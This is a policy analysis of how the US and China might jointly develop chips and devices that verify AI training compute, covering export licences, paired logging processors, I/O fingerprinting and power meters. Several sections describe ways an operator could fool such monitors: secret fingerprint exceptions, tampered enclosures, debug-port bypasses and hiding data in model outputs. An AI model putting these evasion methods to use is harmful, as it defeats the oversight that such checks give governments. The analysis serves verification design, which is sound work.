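| How the American AI chip loads code | US | – | – | – | US |
| How the Chinese AI chip loads code | China | – | – | – | China |
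| American enclosure drawings | Neither | – | Neither | – | Neither |
| Chinese enclosure drawings | China | – | China | – | China |
| Finished American devices | Neither | – | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Finished Chinese devices | China | – | China | China | China |
| Flaw reports to the device's supplier | Neither | – | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Public keys and signed logs | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
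| Leading American AI chips for testing | US | – | – | US | Neither |
| **Total: US / China / neither** | **2 / 4 / 6** | **0 / 0 / 2** | **0 / 2 / 5** | **1 / 1 / 4** | **1 / 4 / 7** |

The count rests on these assumptions:

- The partners are an American company and a Chinese university that is not on the Entity List, and neither does military work.
- The processor signs but does not encrypt, and a factory makes it on a 28-nanometre planar process.
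- The log format is public, but the design files are not.
- Chinese officials read their technology catalogue broadly, so it covers the processor, its enclosure and finished Chinese devices.
- Testers report a flaw only to the device's legal supplier and do not teach the method of attack. The American company is the supplier of the joint design, and the laboratory is the supplier in the last column.
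- The laboratory is in Switzerland, has no Chinese owner and does not work mainly for Chinese companies.
- Nobody has yet chosen the data centres that will use the devices.

If the processor also encrypted its log, the American logic and the finished American devices would need a US licence or an exception. The last assumption matters too, because the supercomputer rule could require a licence for every American device once the partners chose a large Chinese cluster. The count leaves out Chinese data-security assessments and does not reflect how hard each licence is to get. BIS presumes it will deny a licence for the file on how the American AI chip loads code, so this one exchange could delay a project longer than several of the others.

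### A public specification and two private designs

The work would need the fewest licences if an American and a Chinese company each implemented a published specification independently. Each country would put its own processors in its own clusters, and only the specification, public keys and signed logs would cross the border.

The American government would then rely on a Chinese processor, in a Chinese data centre, whose design no American had read. If that processor left every tenth program out of its log, the signature on the log would still be valid, so the log would amount to a signed statement by the country under inspection.

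The two sides could improve on this by exchanging finished samples, which would add one Chinese licence. Testing a sample would show whether it normally records programs correctly, but would be unlikely to uncover a deliberate exception. Suppose the processor does not record any program whose fingerprint begins with a secret 48-bit pattern. Each program a tester tries has about one chance in 281 trillion of matching the pattern. The operator knows the pattern, so it can keep adding meaningless padding to a forbidden program until the fingerprint matches, which would not take long on an AI cluster. To rule this out, the tester would need the design files, which this arrangement lets each side withhold, and a way to check the chip against them.

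### Two processors that have to agree

The secret pattern would fail if an American processor recorded the same programs, as in the redundant design that Aarne and Petrie suggest. In the example, a circuit would compare the two log entries, and the device would lock if they differed. The comparison would happen before either processor signed its entry, because processors with different private keys produce different signatures.

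This works well as a legal strategy for the processor's logic, which neither side has to explain. It also reduces the harm from China's rule that flaws be reported within two days. The Chinese government would learn how to forge the Chinese processor's entries, but a forged entry would not match the American one. Countries outside both blocs could trust the result as long as they believed the blocs were not colluding. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the second processor might raise the cost of the security hardware from about 5 per cent to 10 per cent of the AI chip's cost.

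With a pair of processors, a fault in either one could stop the cluster. Petrie and Aarne mention using three processors that vote. A neutral country could make the third, although its engineers would have to build it from the public specification to avoid new exchanges of controlled files. If the processor only keeps records, the device could raise an alarm instead of locking.

Both sides would still have to trust the enclosure. If a Chinese operator could open it, the operator could send a harmless program to both processors and a forbidden one to the AI chips. The two entries would match, but both would be false. The operator could also replace the comparison circuit with one that always reported agreement. The enclosure would therefore have to protect the processors, the comparison circuit and the wiring that carries code to the processors.

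If the engineers designed that enclosure together, the Chinese side would probably need a licence to share its drawings. Nesting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's would let each side keep its drawings private and exchange only finished parts. But each side would have to test the other's enclosure without knowing how its sensors work, and outside testing gives the least assurance for physical defences.

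The table shows no US licences for this arrangement, on the assumption that each AI-chip maker builds the connection to its own chip and keeps the details private. But an AI chip might accept code through another route, such as a debugging port, and neither processor would record that code. A Chinese reviewer who wanted to rule this out for an American chip would have to ask for the file that BIS presumes it will not license.

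### Devices outside the AI chip

A monitoring device at the edge of the data centre needs much less information about the AI chips. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose one that contains no processor both sides have to trust. All traffic between the cluster and the outside world passes through it:

1. The device overwrites the parts of each data packet's header where the operator could hide a message, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries no message either.
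2. Some of the replacement values have to be random. Each side commits to a number before either reveals its own, and the device combines the two, so neither side controls the result.
3. A processor fingerprints the contents of the packets and sends only the fingerprints to the inspectors.
4. Optical splitters, which divide a beam of light without any electronics, give the operator a copy of everything the inspectors receive. The operator can check that the fingerprints are correct and that nothing else has leaked. The inspectors use splitters to check the operator's parts in a similar way.

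The operator keeps the original data. Inspectors later choose some of the fingerprints, and the operator sends the matching data to a secure facility, which checks the data without showing it to the inspectors. If one record in a thousand is false, checking 3,200 at random gives about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record.

This design is a simpler way than two matching processors to deal with the risk that a foreign device will steal secrets. The splitters let the host watch the outside recorder's output. The recorder also has no control over what the chips may compute, which avoids Aarne and Petrie's objection to guarantee processors built by the other bloc. An American processor could therefore keep the record in a Chinese data centre without the Chinese operator reading its design.

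The device might also stay below some technical thresholds. Cankaya and colleagues give 100 gigabits a second as a typical speed for one link at the edge of a data centre, and they allow for several devices to share the work. A device on a single link would be well below the 500 gigabits a second at which China restricts technology for inspecting network traffic. It could use a reconfigurable chip below the American threshold, which is also 500 gigabits a second.

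Nobody has yet built the device, though Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to take a small team a few months. It would record what enters the cluster, whereas the processor beside the AI chip in the example would record what reaches the chip. An operator could hide code inside an apparently ordinary image or user request, and the design does not limit hidden messages in incoming traffic. Someone would also have to watch the building for other connections. In a worst case with 200,000 AI chips, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could also hide about 40 megabits a second in its models' outputs, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

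Inspectors could learn more by tapping the links between AI chips. Baker and colleagues warn that the strongest taps would require engineers to modify advanced networking hardware that is proprietary or packaged with the chips. The AI-chip maker would then have to share the kind of detail that outside monitoring was meant to let it withhold. Taps are also of little use if the traffic is encrypted and the operator withholds the key.

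To check whether the declared code produced the recorded traffic, inspectors would probably need to rerun some of it on a small cluster that both sides had secured. If that cluster were in China and used leading American chips, the chips would need the US licence listed in the table. The operator could instead convert its code to run on hardware that the inspectors already trust. Emulating the original chips in software would be practical only for very small tests, since an expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated the overhead at around 10,000 times.

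#### Power sensors

A power meter can show whether the declared code accounts for the electricity a cluster used, though it cannot identify the code that ran. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. If a cluster used that much but its declared programs should have needed only 3,000, inspectors would ask what used the other 600.

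Scher and Thiergart rate sensors of this kind as highly feasible within one to two years. An ordinary meter should need no US licence if the Chinese partner is civilian. The readings could be harder to send out of China, where a minute-by-minute record from a large state-owned cluster might count as "important data". Ansari points out that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from, say, a climate simulation, and that no published study gives a false-alarm rate. Baker and colleagues think outside monitoring suits agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing. It would therefore not suit a strict ban on one short program.

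### A laboratory in a neutral country

An international laboratory would give both teams a place to work that neither government owned, but it would change little about what they need permission to share. If an American in Geneva explains to a visitor from Tsinghua how an AI chip loads code, the technology is still subject to US rules and she still needs a licence. She also remains a US person, so section 744.6 still limits the help she can give. A Chinese engineer would likewise need his own government's permission to explain his side's design.

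The laboratory would mainly help with test hardware. Under the assumptions above, it could probably receive leading AI chips without a US licence, and Chinese engineers could attack a sealed device there without anyone shipping those chips to China. This explains the only difference between the first and last columns of the table.

Even that benefit depends on the host country. The November 2026 rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security considers diversion more likely than in most countries. Morrison Foerster reports that the requirement extends to related software and technology, and Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain preapproved parties. Singapore might otherwise have been an obvious choice. A laboratory there could avoid the requirement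 if its parent company were American, but China would hardly regard it as neutral. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) says the Secretary of Commerce can designate more countries, so a project could lose this advantage after choosing its site.

A neutral laboratory would need fewer licences if its own engineers designed the recording processor. If Swiss engineers built it from published files, with no controlled American or Chinese technology, they could generally explain it to both governments under Swiss law alone, although US rules can still cover chips from some foreign factories. American and Chinese experts could then criticise the design in public. Each government would have to believe that the other had not recruited one of the Swiss engineers. The team would also still lack the private details of the AI chips.

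### Would "AI safety in parallel" be enough?

Some cooperation requires no shared hardware. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own AI systems safer for its own security, whatever the other did. The two would talk about emerging threats, ways of testing models for dangerous abilities, and how each regulates AI. Sheehan would share a safety technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable.

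He thinks strong binding agreements are probably out of reach for now and treats them as a possible bonus. He also says the United States should not loosen its chip controls in return for Chinese promises on safety. A chip project that began by asking for AI-chip interface files could easily look like such a bargain. Publishing a specification and building separate prototypes would fit his approach much better.

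Sheehan distinguishes trust from confidence. Americans need not believe Chinese promises, but a serious conversation can show them whether Chinese officials understand a risk and have worked on it. That kind of confidence is useful for a verification chip, but it isn't enough. If Chinese engineers explain very well how to protect a signing key, the Americans learn that those engineers could build a secure processor, but not whether the processors in Chinese data centres work as claimed. Engineers who know how to protect a key are also well placed to steal one. Sheehan does not claim that dialogue would settle this, and he accepts that his approach might be insufficient.

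Separate design can still support verification if each government relies on its own instrument, as in the 1988 nuclear test measurements. Similarly, the United States could place its own recorder at the edge of a Chinese data centre, and China could place one at the edge of an American data centre. Neither government would have to trust a processor the other had designed. They would still have to agree on who watches the building and how to check whether the code that entered the cluster is the code the AI chips ran.

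## Should the two governments make legal room for co-development?

Neither government has much reason to change its export laws if each places its own recorder at the edge of the other's data centres. A change becomes worth considering when engineers want to read and criticise each other's designs. The arguments favour a narrow exception for the guarantee processor and perhaps its enclosure. The case for an exception is much weaker for the inner workings of leading AI chips, because the US government tries hard to keep that technology from China and could not take the knowledge back if an agreement collapsed.

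The published debate mostly concerns cooperation with China on AI safety in general, so not every argument carries over to a chip.

### Would a safer rival be a stronger one?

RAND's commentary *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) mainly warns that methods for making AI safer can also make it more capable. For example, developers use people's ratings to make a model behave better, but the same method can teach it to follow Communist Party ideology. A test of how well a model can hack could help someone train it to hack. Research into how models work internally has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which are especially useful to developers who can't buy the best chips.

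RAND compares these methods with permissive action links, which are locks on nuclear weapons. The United States shared them with the Soviet Union to reduce the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch. It was less willing to share them with Pakistan because American officials feared that better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness.

A processor that counts operations doesn't make a model more capable, which is partly why Bucknall and colleagues consider verification a less risky area for cooperation. The concern about Pakistan is harder to dismiss. Hardware that proves which code a machine is running could also reassure Chinese commanders that nobody had tampered with their AI systems, which might lead them to use AI in more dangerous roles. A better enclosure could make captured Chinese electronics harder for American intelligence agencies to open.

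The best reply is that China already has much of this technology. Its engineers design security chips, and its government restricts exports of trusted computing and cryptographic chip design, so China presumably has knowledge worth protecting. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers would probably discover most American techniques for themselves, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter if AI progress sped up. That is a good reason to withhold the interface files of a leading AI chip, but a weak reason to withhold a signing circuit, since OpenTitan's design is already public. The enclosure is harder to judge, because the best manufacturers publish so little that outsiders can't easily tell how far ahead they are.

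The history of the locks is also a reason to start talking early. According to RAND, earlier contact between experts helped the Americans and Soviets cooperate, while a lack of contact made cooperation with China and Pakistan harder. The New York Times reported in 2007 that Pakistani officials suspected American technology in their warheads might contain a secret switch to disable them. Joint design could address that kind of suspicion. The Soviet case is a weak precedent for joint design, though, because the United States benefited from safer Soviet weapons even if American engineers couldn't inspect the locks, whereas a verification chip helps only if both governments trust it.

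RAND concludes that it may be safer to discuss nontechnical subjects, such as incident reporting, in which China has more regulatory experience. Sheehan, in a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, is more open to technical exchanges. He argues that America's lead in safety testing may not last and that both countries would benefit from sharing Chinese breakthroughs.

### Would China use an agreement to get ahead?

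In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, an essay for the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China wants limits on AI because it intends to break them. They say American companies would obey a treaty because the law would make them, while the Communist Party could let Chinese companies ignore it. Since China is behind in AI models and chips, a slowdown that only the Americans observed would help it catch up. They cite German violations of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations during the Cold War. They also say that arms control treaties limited what the United States could learn about the restricted weapons, while a country that broke the rules could learn more. Instead of a treaty, they would deny China chips, chipmaking tools, software and expertise.

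Distrust is also the reason to want a verification chip, since a government that expected China to comply would hardly need one. The objection therefore depends on whether verification can work. Dodge and Hochberg call verification almost impossible, partly because the same model can write both a legal brief and a phishing campaign. That is a good argument against a treaty banning particular uses of AI. It is less relevant to a limit on training computation, which a chip can count whatever the model is for. They don't examine any method of counting computation. They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing their argument and that they edited it.

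Denying China the technology would require monitoring too. Dodge and Hochberg describe how Singapore charged three men with misrepresenting where AI servers were going, and note that Chinese organisations have sought restricted chips through cloud services. The record of arms control is also more mixed than they suggest. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under a 1987 treaty with extensive inspections, though Washington later accused Russia of violating it and withdrew in 2019.

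A more serious difficulty is that one government may not want an agreement at all. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, accepts that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. A country that expects its lead in AI to become a permanent advantage has little reason to let a rival monitor its progress. In September 2026, President Trump said that the United States led China by at least a year and that "I'm not looking to open it up" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

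Daley considers a less demanding bargain, in which each country declares training runs above a certain size but neither has to stop them. Each would get some warning of what the other was building. A government might accept this even if it refused any limit on training, so a verification chip could be useful without a slowdown.

The reports would still reveal some information, and a long series of them might show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are. Daley expects a circular dispute in which each side reveals less because it fears spying, and opponents of the agreement use the resulting doubt to demand more intrusive checks. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a proposed nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the kind that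 needed inspections.

Engineers can reduce this problem by deciding together what the chip should reveal, but how much uncertainty to accept remains a political choice.

### Chips for safety

In May 2026, when the two governments were considering a dialogue on AI, American commentators disagreed about what China would want in return. Domino Theory, a news site, describes the main positions. Chris McGuire, who had worked on chip controls in the Biden administration, thought China saw the talks as a chance to win concessions. He wanted to combine safety talks with tighter export controls. Anthropic also supports tighter controls, arguing that companies and governments would neglect safety if Chinese models caught up with American ones.

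Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, objected that tighter controls would make technical cooperation harder. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby suggested that Washington consider loosening the controls in exchange for a safety pact, since they had not stopped China from building powerful AI.

A joint chip could easily become part of this bargaining. China might agree to review the American guarantee processor only if its engineers can see how the AI chip beside it reads memory, and then ask for several hundred of the AI chips for testing. Each request may have a sound technical reason, but it would also give China something that export controls now restrict. BIS has already used export controls in bargaining, suspending its Affiliates Rule in exchange for relief from Chinese restrictions on rare-earth minerals.

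The number of test chips should be a minor concern. A cluster of 32 would equal less than 0.004 per cent of the 879,000 AI chips that BIS reportedly approved for China between December 2025 and May 2026. The design files matter more, because engineers would keep what they learned from them even after returning the chips.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue in a Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, that the two governments should keep export controls out of their dialogue. Technical experts from both governments would share ways of testing models and reducing risks, without either side making a concession in return. They reject offering China more powerful chips in exchange for restraining its open-source models. McGuire wants tighter export controls but would also keep them out of the talks.

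This advice is sensible for early talks but awkward for co-development, because an exception for a joint chip would change export controls. The technical experts would know which files the engineers needed but could not discuss permission to share them. MacCarthy and Schonander would allow separate talks on export controls, where an exception could be negotiated. BIS could also write a narrow exception without asking for anything in return. China would then have less to bargain over, but it would have no obligation to let its own engineers share their work.

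MacCarthy and Schonander also think the dialogue should not aim for a binding treaty. If the governments never wanted one, they would have much less use for a verification chip. They would still have to decide whether to prepare in case they changed their minds.

### Is it worth preparing before there is an agreement?

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, responded with 23 recommendations. It says that even by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. If governments wanted an agreement today, they would probably have to rely on large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres.

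Getting legal permission could add to the delay. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could finish one version of flexHEG in under two years. Even if they are right, governments that started arranging licences only after signing an agreement might have no suitable chip for most of the agreement's first few years. Preparing earlier would carry relatively little risk if it meant drafting an exception and choosing possible partners, since neither step involves handing over technology.

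IFP proposes an AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI-testing office. The consortium would fund research, provide hardware for experiments and coordinate construction of a data centre whose work outsiders could verify. It would also run competitions in which teams sign mock agreements about how they will use small computer clusters. Teams could win prizes by cheating undetected or by proving that another team had cheated.

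IFP doesn't list any Chinese members of the consortium. It recommends that the United States and China discuss in their dialogue which verification technologies they would use, so that each can develop its own. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to work with similar institutes elsewhere, including in China, on common verification methods. None of this requires engineers from the two countries to design a chip together, and IFP recommends tighter controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment rather than exemptions.

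IFP acknowledges that American government involvement could make other governments less confident in the technology. It says those governments would ideally take part in the research or at least be able to see it, but it prioritises starting quickly because setting up an international programme would take time.

That seems right for power meters and test clusters, which engineers can replace fairly easily, but it is riskier for the enclosure. If an American team spent two years on a design and then showed it to Chinese reviewers, a single unexplained choice might force the team to start again. The reviewers could raise the problem much earlier if the law allowed them to see the main decisions as the team made them.

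Joint design gives a dishonest partner a chance to insert a flaw, as Bucknall and colleagues warn, but it also lets both sides look for flaws. Whether it is safer than separate design depends largely on how good the reviewers are and whether they see everything. A legal exception that let engineers exchange finished files but not discuss the reasons for their design choices would lose much of the benefit.

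Daley describes a precedent for technical work before a treaty. In 1976, the Group of Scientific Experts began developing and testing methods that became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996. Daley thinks an AI project would need much shorter cycles and could begin with parallel national exercises or unofficial ones. The precedent supports joint testing better than joint design, since seismologists could compare their measurements without revealing how anyone built a bomb or a computer chip.

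RAND's *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026) makes a more general case for contingency planning. According to a summary on Society Speaks, its premise is that keeping options open for future engagement with China serves American interests. It proposes five possible lines of effort, though the summary doesn't name any Chinese partners. Such planning doesn't commit the United States to cooperate, but it could draw criticism that the government is preparing to give away technology, which might make later cooperation harder.

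### Chinese views

Beijing has called for substantive technical engagement but has not published a clear agenda, Xiao (2026) notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Xiao is deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS).

Xiao proposes a joint technical working group that would meet regularly, as well as meetings online or in third countries where experts could disagree openly. Researchers would need assurance that taking part in good faith would not cause them trouble with later travel or academic exchanges. An engineer who could face a Chinese exit ban or lose an American visa has good reason to want that assurance. But Xiao's article does not propose verification hardware or exemptions from export law.

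Xiao suggests that the two governments create a channel for notifying each other of AI vulnerabilities, which would indirectly help a joint chip project. If the channel covered flaws in verification hardware, Chinese testers might have an approved way to warn their American colleagues, though China would probably have to adjust its rules on unpublished vulnerabilities first.

China and the United States distrust each other's technology. Xiao reports that China's national vulnerability database identified what it called a backdoor in Claude, and that Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model at work. Chinese officials who distrust American software would be unlikely to accept a sealed American processor based only on a summary.

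Xiao also asks both governments not to introduce new sanctions or technology restrictions shortly before talks. The Chinese government has taken a firmer position on export controls. When the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the possibility of sanctions against Chinese AI companies, China's Ministry of Commerce accused the United States of double standards and "AI hegemonism". China may therefore see an exemption for one chip project as a small correction to rules it considers illegitimate, while American officials would see it as a concession.

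At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for laws, technological monitoring and early-warning systems, and said AI should always remain under human control. These general principles do not commit China to letting another country monitor its data centres. A collection of essays from CISS, a centre at Tsinghua, covers AI safety and cooperation, artificial general intelligence, military uses and disinformation. The centre's dialogue with American experts has also produced research on terminology, which would help engineers write a joint specification.

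### What did the September 2026 summit agree?

American and Chinese negotiators discussed AI during trade talks shortly before the summit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. Trump and Xi then agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits.

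*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House expected the dialogue to meet by November 2026. The term "super intelligence" reflects Trump's dislike of the word "artificial". China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House did not say when the channel for reporting AI incidents would open, which incidents it would cover or what information each side would share.

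The reported terms of the September agreement include neither verification research nor legal exemptions. IFP has proposed adding verification technologies to the agenda. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, wants to add an emergency telephone line, a common definition of a serious security threat from AI, a working group on testing, and talks on slowing frontier AI. Bessent said on 8 September that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't. Reliable verification would make it possible to check whether China had paused, but it would not persuade China to pause.

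If the governments added a joint chip to the agenda, they would have to decide who would run the work. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has an institution with both the technical expertise and the authority to manage AI cooperation. In the US, CAISI tests advanced models but can't regulate them, while security agencies have more power but less experience testing models. China has a similar division between expertise and authority.

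The first official US-China AI talks, held in Geneva in May 2024, did not lead to lasting cooperation. MacCarthy and Schonander blame a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political officials. Asia Society says general diplomats and White House staff ran the American side, and that the channel ended with the change of administration. On either account, political approval was not enough to keep the talks going.

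The choice of US agency matters legally because the existing exception for joint government programmes requires an agency head to authorise each exporter. The Commerce Department is a plausible choice because it contains both CAISI and BIS, but CAISI's position is insecure. The White House pushed out CAISI's new head four days into the job in April 2026. Another option is the Energy Department, which has tested AI models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since 2024 and whose laboratories know how to verify nuclear agreements. However, its nuclear weapons laboratories are not normally allowed to admit Chinese citizens to their non-public areas, so the joint work would have to take place elsewhere.
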